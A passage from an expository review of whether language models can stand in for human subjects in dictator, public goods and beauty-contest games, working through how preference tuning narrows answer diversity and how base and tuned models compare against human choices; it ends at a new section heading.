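Raising the temperature widens a sample, but it has a limitation that is easy to miss. The model in section 1's example gave half nine times as often as nothing at temperature 1, and three times as often at temperature 2. At higher temperatures the ratio approaches 1 but never falls below it. In Engel's meta-analysis, people gave nothing about twice as often as they gave half. No temperature can produce that ratio from this model, and mixing runs at several temperatures can't either, because half is the more common answer in all of them. (If the model reasons before it answers, temperature also affects the reasoning, and the order could change.)

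Teo (2026) tested the settings together in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft by one independent researcher. The study used a single family of models, Qwen 2.5, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo tested every combination of size, five temperatures, three framings (neutral, cooperative and competitive), base and instruction-tuned versions, and two levels of quantization (storing parameters at lower precision to save memory), for a total of 360 specifications.

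Each specification played a ten-round public goods game with the payoffs from section 1 and a beauty contest. In the beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 picks 33, and a player who expects others to pick 33 picks 22. If everyone continues this reasoning indefinitely, they all pick 0. Game theorists call the number of reasoning steps a player takes the player's level, or level-k.

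In the beauty contest, models of each size concentrated their guesses on one or two numbers, while people's guesses formed a large cluster around 22 to 33 and a smaller one around 50 and above. The 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. Raising the temperature evidently has no effect when a model gives one answer nearly all the probability.

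The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances come only from the public goods game, for which Teo compared the models with 96 people who had played it in St. Gallen, Switzerland. The average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was between 0.40 and 0.52 for every size of model, and the average Wasserstein distance was between 4.5 and 6.5 tokens out of 20.

These figures are weaker evidence of a narrow spread than they appear. They average over all ten rounds, and people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round while the models' contributions rose slightly. By the last round, people were contributing about 3 tokens, and the instruction-tuned models with neutral framing were contributing between 8 and 16. Even if the models' contributions had the human spread around those averages, their distribution would still be far from the human one. The figures also average over about 60 specifications per size, so an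 individual specification could have come closer, although Teo reports that none reproduced the human distribution.

Teo's result for pooling is more encouraging. Relative dispersion rose from 0.109 for a single specification to 0.179 for a pool of different ones, closing about three-quarters of the gap to the human value of 0.200. However, Teo doesn't name the game behind these numbers or define relative dispersion, so they can't be compared with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances, and it is hard to say how impressive they are.

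Teo concludes that the variance from changing the settings is mostly decision noise, since a higher temperature only widens the spike that identical agents produce. This seems right for temperature, for the reasons given in section 1. It is less clear for a pool of specifications, because a difference between a small model and a large one is not noise if it persists across decisions. The study doesn't test this directly, since Teo compared whole distributions, not individuals across games. Teo recommends varying the agents rather than the temperature, arguing that the missing variation lies between subjects.

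Another of Teo's results suggests that different models can behave like different types of player. Teo told three of the models how much the rest of the group would contribute and recorded their responses, as Fischbacher and colleagues had done with students. For each extra token from the others, the 1.5-billion-parameter model added 0.12 to 0.23 tokens, the 7-billion one 0.25 to 0.34, and the 32-billion one 0.47 to 0.70. Teo puts the figure for human conditional cooperators at 0.5 to 0.7, so the largest model behaved much like a human conditional cooperator.

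But the pool contains no free riders like those among Fischbacher and colleagues' students. Average contributions in the later rounds stayed well above zero in all 360 specifications. Each group also consisted of agents with identical settings, so combining their answers afterwards can't show how a conditional cooperator reacts to a free rider in the same group, which is a large part of what economists study in this game.

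### The same histogram without the types

Suppose everyone plays two games. In a dictator game they either split the money or keep it, and in a prisoner's dilemma they either cooperate or defect. The table shows three invented samples.

| Sample | Splits, cooperates | Splits, defects | Keeps, cooperates | Keeps, defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People of two types | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Pool of two models | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
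| One model choosing at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In every sample, half the subjects split evenly in the first game and half cooperate in the second, so comparing the samples one histogram at a time gives a distance of zero. Suppose a researcher then has the subjects who shared in the first game play the second with each other. All of the human sharers cooperate, but none of those simulated by the pool of two models do. Each model in the pool does the same thing every time, but the one that gives half in the first game defects in the second.

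With a stake of 200 rupees, Kimi K1.5 gave away 47% as dictator but offered only 0.5% as proposer, where it risked rejection. No ordinary kind of person would make both choices. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a dictator who gives about half must have a β of at least one half, and a proposer with a β above one half would offer an equal split even without fear of rejection. Polachek and colleagues found that five of the ten models generally gave more as dictators than they offered as proposers, whereas people usually do the opposite.

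Xie and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro often split the money evenly as dictator but offered $90 to $99 out of $100 in many runs as ultimatum proposer.

If models were like stable types, those that gave the most as dictators would also tend to offer the most as proposers. Across the ten models in the table above, the correlation between average dictator giving and average proposer offers is about 0.24, indistinguishable from zero with so few models. DeepSeek-R1 is the best candidate for a stable type, since it gave essentially nothing as dictator and little as proposer at every stake.

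*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a theoretical paper, proposes tests that measure more than the size of the spread, such as whether departures from the textbook solution depend on earlier rounds and whether they persist when the prompt is paraphrased. Gemini's response to "BTC" would presumably fail the paraphrase test. The paper's main claim, that models retrieve the textbook solution in well-known games, fits the evidence less well. In the ultimatum game, that solution is to offer almost nothing, but Mistral and the smaller Llama offered more than 60%.

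### Whether shares of models can stand for shares of people

Even if every model had a stable type, a researcher would still have to decide how much weight to give each one. Equal weights are the usual default, but the simulated population's generosity then depends on which models happen to be available, and can change when a company withdraws one. At 200 rupees, the ten proposers offer an average of 25%. Without Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K1.5, the average rises to 36%.

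Weighting models by how many people use them would be the right choice for predicting what happens when people let AI systems bargain for them, since the models would then make the decisions. It is little help in predicting how people themselves bargain, because people don't choose a chatbot for its behavior in dictator games, and a user's generosity need not resemble the chatbot's.

The remaining option is to fit each model's weight in the pool to human data, as Horton and colleagues did with personas. The average gift in Engel's meta-analysis is 28%. At 200 rupees, Sonnet 4.5 always gives half and DeepSeek-R1 always gives nothing, so a sample with 57% Sonnet and 43% DeepSeek matches that average and even has peaks at nothing and at half. At 2,000 rupees, Sonnet gives a fifth in every run, so the same sample averages 11% and contains no gifts of half. At 200,000 rupees, those gifts return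 and the average is 28% again. People do tend to give a smaller share when the stakes are higher, but they don't show this drop and recovery.

The 57% is therefore the weight that made two particular models fit one set of choices, not an estimate of how many people are egalitarian. A share of models would correspond to a share of people only if each model behaved like one recognizable kind of person across games and stakes, and if weights fitted to one set of human choices predicted another. The models would also have to cover the whole range of human choices, because a mixture can't contain a choice that none of its models makes. None of these five studies tested a pool of models this way.

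## How preference tuning turns a majority preference into a near-uniform answer

Chatbots from different companies all go through preference tuning, which could explain why each gives such repetitive answers to a dictator game. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), Robert Kirk and colleagues compared models tuned with RLHF to models that had only learned to imitate good answers. The RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs, but their outputs were less diverse.

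In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show mathematically why a modest majority among raters is enough to make one answer almost certain under the usual training objective. We can follow their proof using the example of a dictator who can only split $10 equally or keep it all.

### From a 60% majority to a 98% answer

Suppose that a share p of raters prefer "split equally" to "keep all". Developers who use RLHF first turn such comparisons into a numerical reward r for each answer. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which

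P(raters prefer split) = exp(r_split) / (exp(r_split) + exp(r_keep))

With enough comparisons, the fitted rewards reproduce the raters' shares exactly, which means that

r_split − r_keep = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 60% of raters prefer the equal split, the difference in reward is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At this point the reward still reflects how large the majority was.

The developers then train the model to earn a high average reward without moving far from the model they started with. They subtract a penalty, which is κ times the KL divergence between the tuned model and the starting model. If q is the probability that the tuned model splits equally and q₀ is the same probability in the starting model, training maximizes

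q × r_split + (1 − q) × r_keep − κ × [q ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

At the best q, a tiny further increase would add as much to the penalty as to the average reward. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r_split − r_keep = κ × [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(q₀/(1 − q₀))]

Substituting the fitted rewards and solving for the odds gives

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/κ)

The tuned model's odds are therefore the starting odds times the raters' odds raised to the power 1/κ. DPO has the same optimum. The table shows how often the tuned model splits equally when 60% of raters prefer that answer.

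| κ | Starting model splits 50% of the time | Starting model splits 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 96% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set κ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, when 80% of raters prefer an answer, the model gives it 99.9999% of the time at κ = 0.1. At κ = 0.01, if the starting odds are even, the model gives an answer preferred by only 51% of raters 98% of the time.

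A model that splits equally 98% of the time has about a three in five chance of doing so in every one of 30 runs. GPT-4's 30 equal splits in Mei and colleagues' study are therefore what we would expect from a 60% majority and κ = 0.1, though many other combinations would also produce them.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the maximization of expected reward and treats the penalty only as a counteracting force. The formula supports the second view, because a larger κ reduces the influence of the raters' majority, and with no penalty the model would always give the majority answer.

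The penalty has a design problem, however, because a single number, κ, determines both how much the tuned model sharpens the raters' majority and how close it stays to the starting model. For the tuned model to match the raters' 60%, κ has to be 1 if the starting model splits 50% of the time, but about 0.32 if the starting model splits only 30% of the time. Developers normally use one value for a whole training run, so it can't be right for every prompt.

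### When the starting model is already lopsided

Setting κ to 1 removes the sharpening but leaves the starting odds in the formula. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that these odds alone can make minority preferences almost disappear, which they call preference collapse. They assume that the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly and that training finds the best possible policy, so bad data and bad optimization do not explain the collapse.

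Suppose 40% of raters prefer the equal split, but the starting model chooses it 99% of the time. With a strong penalty (κ = 1), the tuned model still splits equally 98.5% of the time, so it keeps nearly all of the starting model's bias. At κ = 0.1 the figure drops to 63%. With a weak penalty (κ = 0.01), the model practically always keeps everything, which exaggerates the raters' majority preference.

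Xiao and colleagues used two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, to check how strongly starting models favor one answer over another. For each prompt they generated two answers and computed the starting model's relative probability of each. These probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more even.

They suggest that length may be the reason, since a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and so shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If so, the result matters less for experiments in which a subject only names an amount, because "$5" and "$0" are equally long and length would not make a starting model favor one 99 to 1.

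GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine what the objective would produce if training solved it perfectly. When the penalty is weak, small differences in reward produce enormous differences in probability. They calculate that with a penalty weight of κ = 0.001, which they call a commonly used value, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two initially equally likely answers 2.6 × 10⁴³ times more likely than the other.

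If two answers earn the same reward, training leaves their relative odds unchanged, whatever the value of κ. Equal rewards are typical in training on math problems, where every correct solution earns 1 point. GX-Chen and colleagues count it as a failure of diversity when a rare correct solution stays rare. For a silicon sample, keeping the original odds could be an advantage, because a starting model that matched the human proportions would still match them after training.

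Another common suggestion is to reverse the KL divergence, since textbooks describe the forward version as one that spreads probability over all the peaks of a distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition doesn't carry over to reward maximization with a flexible model. The forward penalty leads to a different formula, in which an answer's probability is

κ × starting probability / (Λ − reward)

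where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the 60% majority with even starting odds, this gives 89% equal splits at κ = 0.1 and 99% at κ = 0.01. The forward penalty is gentler than the usual one at the same κ, but weakening it has the same effect.

### More than two answers

A real dictator can give any amount, so the formula has to cover more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues show that the tuned model's probability of each answer is then proportional to its starting probability times (the share of people who like that answer best)^(1/κ). In their example, a survey question about reducing income inequality, opinion divides 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% among four policies. With equal starting probabilities and κ = 0.1, a tuned model would pick the most popular policy more than 99.99% of the time. The most popular answer can therefore dominate the model's responses even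 if only a plurality of people prefer it.

This version assumes that one reward per answer can describe people's choices from any list of answers. This implies that adding an option never changes the relative popularity of the others, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF and IIA* that preferences over text violate this property because many answers are near-duplicates. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, adding "feline" to the list should divide the cat lovers between two words and leave the share for "dog" at one half. A model with equal rewards for all three words predicts that "dog" drops to one third.

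Xu and colleagues say that this flaw is not pronounced in the standard procedure, where raters compare two answers at a time, but becomes serious when they choose from longer lists. Suppose raters see three wordings of an equal split and one answer that keeps everything, and 60% of them want to share. Each wording wins 20% of the votes and the selfish answer wins 40%, so the fitted reward ranks the selfish answer highest. If all four answers start out equally likely, then at κ = 0.1 the tuned model keeps everything 99.7% of the time, even though most raters want to share. Xu and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in an experiment with lists of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. The learned reward ranked the GPT-3.5 answers higher even when a large majority of the annotators preferred GPT-4's.

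### Why the favored answer is usually a fair one

Sharpening can explain why a model gives nearly the same answer every time, but not why that answer is so often an equal split. In Engel's meta-analysis, 36% of dictators gave nothing and 17% gave half. If these two groups rated answers according to what they would do themselves, 68% would prefer "keep all" to an equal split. With even starting odds and κ = 0.1, the tuned model would then keep everything 99.9% of the time. Most of the chatbots in the previous sections favor sharing instead. For tuning on these ratings to produce a model that favors an equal split, the starting model would have to favor half over nothing by more than 1,800 to 1.

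A more likely explanation is that raters judge what an assistant should say. Someone who would keep the $10 may still prefer a chatbot that recommends sharing it. Training would then amplify the majority view of good advice rather than reproduce the distribution of behavior. This fits the pattern, but no study in this section tested it directly by asking the same people both to play a dictator game and to rate a chatbot's answers to one. Such an experiment would be cheap, and it would show how far the majority's behavior differs from the advice the majority prefers. The explanation also can't apply to every model, since Gemma 3 offered nothing in every run of Cook and colleagues' game.

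*Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper, proposes a further cause that it calls typicality bias: raters tend to like familiar, predictable text, whatever its other merits. We can write this as a bonus of t × ln(starting probability) added to each answer's reward. The tuned model's odds become

(starting odds)^(1 + t/κ) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/κ)

where p is now the share of raters who would prefer the equal split on its merits alone. Even if the raters are evenly divided on the merits, the tuned model exaggerates whatever the starting model already found most probable. If the starting model splits equally 60% of the time and κ is 0.1, then t = 0.1 raises this to 69% and t = 0.5 raises it to 92%. This would also undo GX-Chen and colleagues' result for equal rewards, because two equally good answers would no longer earn the same reward if one was more familiar.

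The most direct evidence about raters is for typicality bias. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that among answers of similar correctness, human raters tended to prefer those to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The raters were judging ordinary chatbot answers, so it is unclear how much the bias would affect a choice between two dollar amounts.

Sharpening follows mathematically from the training objective, and GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed it in small simulations. When Slocum and colleagues changed the part of the objective that controls sharpening, the variety of a real language model's answers changed as predicted. But nobody in these studies measured p on a set of questions and checked whether the tuned model's odds followed the formula.

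Sharpening is also often desirable. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree about 37% of the time in a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. When it is, raising the majority's odds to a high power corrects individual mistakes, much as a majority vote would. But the Bradley-Terry reward is the same whether 60% of people firmly want to share and 40% firmly don't, or everyone wavers and picks sharing 60% of the time. Training therefore removes real disagreement about fairness along with the noise.

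### What the formula leaves out

These results describe the best possible solution to the training problem, which real training doesn't reach. Developers often stop early because a model trained on a reward for too long starts to exploit flaws in that reward. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early lessens the bias but can't remove it, because training still moves toward a biased target. In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained a model for 5,000 steps of eight comparisons each, and the same parameters had to handle every kind of prompt.

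That sharing matters because the formula treats each prompt separately, as if raters had compared answers to that exact question many times. Preference datasets consist mostly of requests for help and conversation, so few raters have probably judged a $10 dictator game. A chatbot's answer to it must come largely from what the model learned about fairness, helpfulness or tone on other prompts. Nobody knows what p is for a prompt that raters never saw, and even perfect training would not guarantee the formula's result there.

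The value of κ is also hard to interpret on its own, because only the ratio of reward to κ affects the optimum. If a reward model overfits and doubles the true difference between two answers, κ = 0.1 has the same effect as κ = 0.05 would with accurate rewards. Xiao and colleagues suggest that κ may partly compensate for such errors, in which case a value below 1 would do less harm than the table implies.

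For the same reasons, we can't infer raters' opinions from a chatbot's answers. With even starting odds, a model that splits equally 98% of the time could result from a 60% majority at κ = 0.1 or an 83% majority at κ = 0.4. The next section covers direct comparisons of base and tuned models with human choices, which are better evidence about what tuning does in these games.

### Training methods meant to keep the variety

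The KL penalty consists of two parts that Slocum and colleagues propose to separate. One is cross-entropy, which penalizes answers that the starting model finds improbable. The other is entropy, which rewards the tuned model for spreading its probability over many answers. In their method, Soft Preference Learning, κ controls only the first part, and a new weight a controls the second. The optimal odds become

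(starting odds)^(κ/a) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/a)

Setting a = κ gives the standard method. If the majority is 60% and the starting model splits 30% of the time, then with a = 1 and κ = 0.1 the tuned model splits 58% of the time, close to the majority's share. The standard method with the same κ gives 96%.

Slocum and colleagues tested their method against DPO on versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured variety and quality in several ways. On all nine combinations of measures, their method gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than raising DPO's temperature did, and it beat every sampling method they tried on six of the nine. At high temperatures, DPO's answers became strings of unrelated word fragments, while the new method's answers generally stayed readable.

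Their method solved 58% of the hardest grade-school math problems within 128 attempts, compared with 49% for standard DPO and 54% for DPO at a slightly higher temperature. On these problems, extra variety gives the model more ways to find a solution. Standard DPO did best on problems of medium difficulty. On multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well after DPO than before, and a higher entropy weight reversed this.

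The test closest to social preferences used 60 political statements, with 32 answers to each. A separate model rated each answer from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Setting a to twice κ produced more varied opinions than standard DPO. Raising DPO's temperature to 1.4 also did, but the resulting text was less coherent. Slocum and colleagues did not compare either spread with that of human respondents, so we don't know whether the opinions varied the way people's do.

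The method also has less to offer in a dictator game than in an essay. For a fixed κ, its optimal policy is the standard tuned policy with every complete answer's probability raised to the power κ/a. If the complete answer is a single token, this is equivalent to raising the temperature to a/κ. Therefore, if standard tuning makes giving half more common than giving nothing, no value of a can reverse that order, just as no temperature can. Slocum and colleagues also found that quality declined as a approached 1, so they recommend a compromise that would still overstate the majority.

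Xiao and colleagues removed the starting model from the objective and maximized the reward plus the entropy of the answers. The optimum then matches the raters' shares exactly, regardless of the starting model's probabilities. But the starting model also keeps the text grammatical, and without it their tuned models sometimes produced nonsense, such as the word "thank" repeated hundreds of times. They therefore applied the new rule only to answers that are reasonably probable under the starting model.

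This conditional version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, but it usually made the models' text less diverse, as measured by entropy. Matching preferences between pairs of answers is evidently a separate goal from producing varied text. Xiao and colleagues also checked the preference match only against a reward model, not against people.

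Other methods change the reward itself:

- GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of less probable good answers so that every answer above a quality threshold becomes equally likely. They report better quality and more diversity in both language models and models that design molecules.
- *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that an outcome earns less the more often the model already produces it. The aim is to make outcomes occur in proportion to their rewards.
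- *MaD-RL* (2026) rewards a model for matching a target distribution that the researcher supplies, and it tracks progress by counting the model's answers. In a dictator game, the target would be a histogram of human gifts, which a researcher would first need to collect from people.

Two further proposals are based on the observation that one reward can't represent people who disagree. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Rémi Munos and colleagues look for a mixture of answers that raters prefer to any alternative at least half the time. In a numerical version of their three-group example, 40% of people prefer answer A to C, 30% prefer B to A and 30% prefer C to B, and each group is otherwise indifferent. A model that maximizes a single fitted reward always gives A. If the first two groups swap sizes, it always gives B. The Nash solution instead gives A, B and C with probabilities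 of 30%, 40% and 30% before the swap and 30%, 30% and 40% after it.

The example depends on circular preferences, in which every answer loses to some other answer. If the only answers are "split equally" and "keep all", and 60% of people prefer the equal split, the Nash solution is to split every time, because that majority prefers it to any mixture that sometimes keeps everything. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that such methods lead to proportional representation under some conditions, but object that the methods require complicated training with several interacting agents.

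*MaxMin-RLHF*, by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), fits a separate reward for each group of raters, then tunes the model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. They report improvements for minority groups without a loss for the majority. That goal is reasonable for an assistant that has to serve everyone, but it ignores how large the groups are. If one group wants equal splits and the other wants to keep everything, the best compromise under this goal is to do each half the time, whether the groups are 60% and 40% of the population or 90% and 10%.

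The table shows what each objective would produce in the worked example, where 60% of raters prefer the equal split, the starting model chooses it 30% of the time, and κ is 0.1. The last two rows leave out the KL penalty, which would pull the result toward the starting model.

| Method | Equal splits at the optimum |
|---|---|
| Standard RLHF or DPO | 96% |
| Slocum and colleagues, a = 0.2 | 83% |
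| Slocum and colleagues, a = 1 | 58% |
| Xiao and colleagues' matching rule | 60% |
| GX-Chen and colleagues, if both answers count as good | 50% |
| Nash learning | 100% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 50% |

Only two of these settings come close to the raters' 60%, and that figure measures how many people prefer a given answer from an assistant, not how many would share their own money.

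## Base and tuned models tested against human choices

Many developers publish both a base model and the chatbot they trained from it, so researchers can test both against the same human data. Two large studies have done this, and their results seem to favor different versions for simulating the dictator game. One found that tuned models predict people better in one-shot games, and a dictator game is one-shot. The other found that base models do better on questions that divide people, and people disagree widely about how much to give.

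"Tuned" covers more here than the preference tuning described in the previous section. Most tuned models in both studies also went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers, so neither study's main comparison isolates the effect of preference tuning.

### Predicting 10,050 decisions

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well base and tuned models predicted people's decisions in four kinds of multi-round game. They tested 120 pairs, each from a single developer, with models ranging from 135 million to 72 billion parameters.

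| Game | What the person decides | Decisions | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Accept or reject a proposed division of money | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Buy or refuse a product after hearing from a seller who profits from any sale, whether the product is good or bad | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Accept a price, reject it, or trade elsewhere for no gain | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
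| Repeated matrix games | Cooperate or defect; which of two options to coordinate on | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

The human participants played against language models or strategies derived from one. The experimenters didn't tell them this in the first three games, and told participants in the matrix games only that they might face an artificial agent.

Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and the game so far, stopping just before the person's decision. Instead of asking it to play, they read the probability of each possible answer from its next-token scores. If a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, its predicted chance of acceptance is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36), or 60%. They then correlated these predictions with what people did and judged the model with the higher correlation to be the better predictor.

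Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons with tuned models, or 9.7 to 1. That count leaves out pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid answers, and pairs in which both correlations were below 0.3. Without these filters, base models still won 380 of 480 comparisons, though that is a smaller share.

The base and tuned versions of the same model can differ greatly. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.39 with people's decisions, while the tuned version had −0.27. The tuned model therefore tended to predict acceptance where people were less likely to accept, which is a different failure from giving the same answer every time. Even the best base models reached a correlation of only about 0.45 in bargaining, which corresponds to about a fifth of the variance in people's decisions.

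Prompt format could explain this result, because tuned models are normally prompted with a chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply. Shapira and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with identical formats. Base models won 5.0 to 1 when both models were given plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both were given the chat template, which the base models had never been trained on. Format may account for part of the original lead, but most of the lead remains when the formats match.

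Some of the reworded prompts for bargaining and negotiation asked the model to predict what a human would do, and others told it to be selfish or to value fairness. Base models beat tuned models in 959 of 1,003 comparisons across the ten versions that produced enough usable data, including 100 of 106 with the selfish persona. A short instruction to be selfish evidently doesn't restore whatever the tuned models lack.

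Base models gave valid answers reliably only when the prompt ended with a partly completed data field for the decision. With a looser ending such as "Answer:", the probability they assigned to valid answers fell from about 90% to below 10%. A researcher who gives a base model ordinary experimental instructions may therefore get mostly text that isn't a choice.

### Where tuned models predict better

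Shapira and colleagues also tested the models on about 93,000 human decisions from 2,416 one-shot games in which two players each choose between two actions. Tuned models won 57 of 71 comparisons on these games (4.1 to 1) and led in all 12 types of game. On 1,001 choices between two lotteries, which involve no other player, they won 62 of 90 (2.2 to 1).

The same reversal appears at the start of the longer games. In round one, tuned models led 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though only the bargaining lead is clearly larger than chance would produce. From round two onward, base models led 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8 in the same games. The matrix games have no round-one figure because every player in that round faces one of only two situations, which is too few for a useful correlation. In the prisoner's dilemma, tuned models led 20 to 12 over rounds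 one to three but trailed 23 to 93 over rounds four to seven.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models normative, meaning that their predictions move from how people do act toward how people should act. The two are fairly close in a one-shot game, where the share of people choosing an action had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's. The average correlation with the equilibrium was 0.41 for tuned models' predictions and 0.28 for base models'. After a few rounds people retaliate, bluff and respond to each other's reputations, and raters are unlikely to reward a chatbot for endorsing such behavior. The selective pattern counts against the simpler explanation that tuning damages a model, since a damaged model should do worse everywhere.

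This account uses "normative" for two standards that conflict in a dictator game. The equilibrium for self-interested players is to give nothing, while raters would probably approve of sharing. GPT-4's $50 gifts in Mei and colleagues' study fit the raters' standard, not the equilibrium. A lean toward equilibrium in matrix games therefore doesn't show which way tuned models lean when they divide money, or whether that lean brings their choices closer to people's.

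The one-shot results also contain an unexplained discrepancy. The paper's table of individual pairs lists correlations between −0.13 and 0.16 for these games, for both base and tuned models. If those figures were right, the filter would have removed every pair instead of leaving 71, and neither kind of model would have predicted human choices well. The table may contain an error, but until this is resolved, the one-shot result is less secure than the one for repeated games.

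### Questions on which people disagree

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the spread of a sample's answers. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, including attitude surveys, moral dilemmas, personality tests and choices between lotteries, all in multiple-choice form. A prompt describes a group of people, such as American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the model predicts what share of them chose each option.

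The score is based on total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / uniform guess's distance from people)

Suppose people divide 60%, 30% and 10% among three options, and a model predicts 50%, 30% and 20%. Its distance is 10 points. A uniform guess, which gives each option a third, is 26.7 points away, so the model scores 62.5. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model no better than the uniform guess scores 0. (The benchmark divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, because a single question on which people split evenly would make the denominator zero.)

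Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models in the study, at 40.8. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. No base version of Claude is public, so this ranking doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. Hu and colleagues therefore also compared 13 base models with the tuned versions of the same models.

The researchers sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, measured as the entropy of the human answers divided by the maximum possible for that number of options. This measure is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people split evenly across the options. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions with strong agreement. The gain shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew and reached zero when the disagreement measure was about 0.8. Above that, tuning lowered the score.

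Hu and colleagues then divided the effect of tuning into two parts. Tuned models' predictions had a normalized entropy 0.11 lower than base models' predictions, and each unit of entropy was associated with a 15.6-point higher score in their regression. Narrower predictions therefore lowered the score by an estimated 1.74 points (calculated from unrounded figures). The other part was a gain of 6.46 points, which they attribute to benefits such as following instructions better, so tuning raised the score by 4.72 points overall. The estimate assumes that extra entropy helps equally on every question, although it should lower the score on questions where people agree.

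Some of the 6.46-point gain may also come from a difference in method. The researchers read base models' predictions from token probabilities but asked tuned models to write down percentages. When they read token probabilities from tuned models too, every one they checked did much worse, and many scored far below zero.

Silicon samples consist of a model's own answers rather than its estimates of other people's, so the difference between the two matters. *SimBench* credits a tuned model for writing that 40% of people keep everything, even if the model itself never does. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports this gap between a model's estimates and its own answers. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that tuned models did at least as well as their base versions on questions about real-world distributions, in all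 the families it compared. Tuning seems to leave much of a model's knowledge of human variety intact while keeping that variety out of its answers.

Base models' advantage on divisive questions could come partly from giving the options similar probabilities, rather than from predicting how people divide. If people split evenly, a model that gives every option the same probability is exactly right, even if it has learned nothing about how they choose. Many base models in the study were not far from such a guess. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, scored just 1.2.

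### What this implies for a dictator game

Neither study used dictator or public goods data. Hu and colleagues considered the MobLab records that Mei and colleagues had used, but left them out because they contain too few questions and lack detailed demographics.

We can still estimate where a dictator game would fall on the scale of disagreement. Suppose people give whole dollars out of $10 and, as in Engel's figures, 36% give nothing, 17% give half and 5.4% give everything. If the remaining gifts are spread evenly from $1 to $4, the entropy is 2.55 bits, or 0.74 of the maximum of 3.46. If they are spread evenly over all eight remaining amounts, it is 0.86 of the maximum. These values fall on either side of 0.8, the point where tuning stopped helping in *SimBench*. If the only options are "keep all" and "split equally", Engel's proportions give 0.90, which favors the base model. The second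 study's advice therefore depends on which choices the experimenter offers.

The two studies also measure different things, so their results need not conflict. Suppose people cooperate 30%, 50% and 70% of the time in three one-shot games, and three hypothetical models predict these rates.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Correlation with people | Average distance, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
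| People | 30% | 50% | 70% | | |
| Sharpened model | 1% | 50% | 99% | 1.0 | 19.3 |
| Hesitant model | 50% | 45% | 55% | 0.5 | 13.3 |
| Model that always predicts 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | undefined | 13.3 |

The sharpened model does better on Shapira and colleagues' measure because it correctly predicts which games produce more cooperation, but a sample drawn from it would be almost unanimous in two of the three games. The hesitant model does better on total variation distance, though no better than a model that makes the same prediction for every game.

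Stretching all of a model's predictions away from the middle, or squeezing them toward it, by a constant factor doesn't change the correlation, so correlation can't detect the loss of spread derived in the previous section. It also can't evaluate a single dictator game, because everyone reads the same prompt. Shapira and colleagues show that tuned models predict the wrong decisions in long games. They describe this as behavioral evidence for preference collapse, but it could happen with or without a narrower spread.

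### The closest test with money at stake

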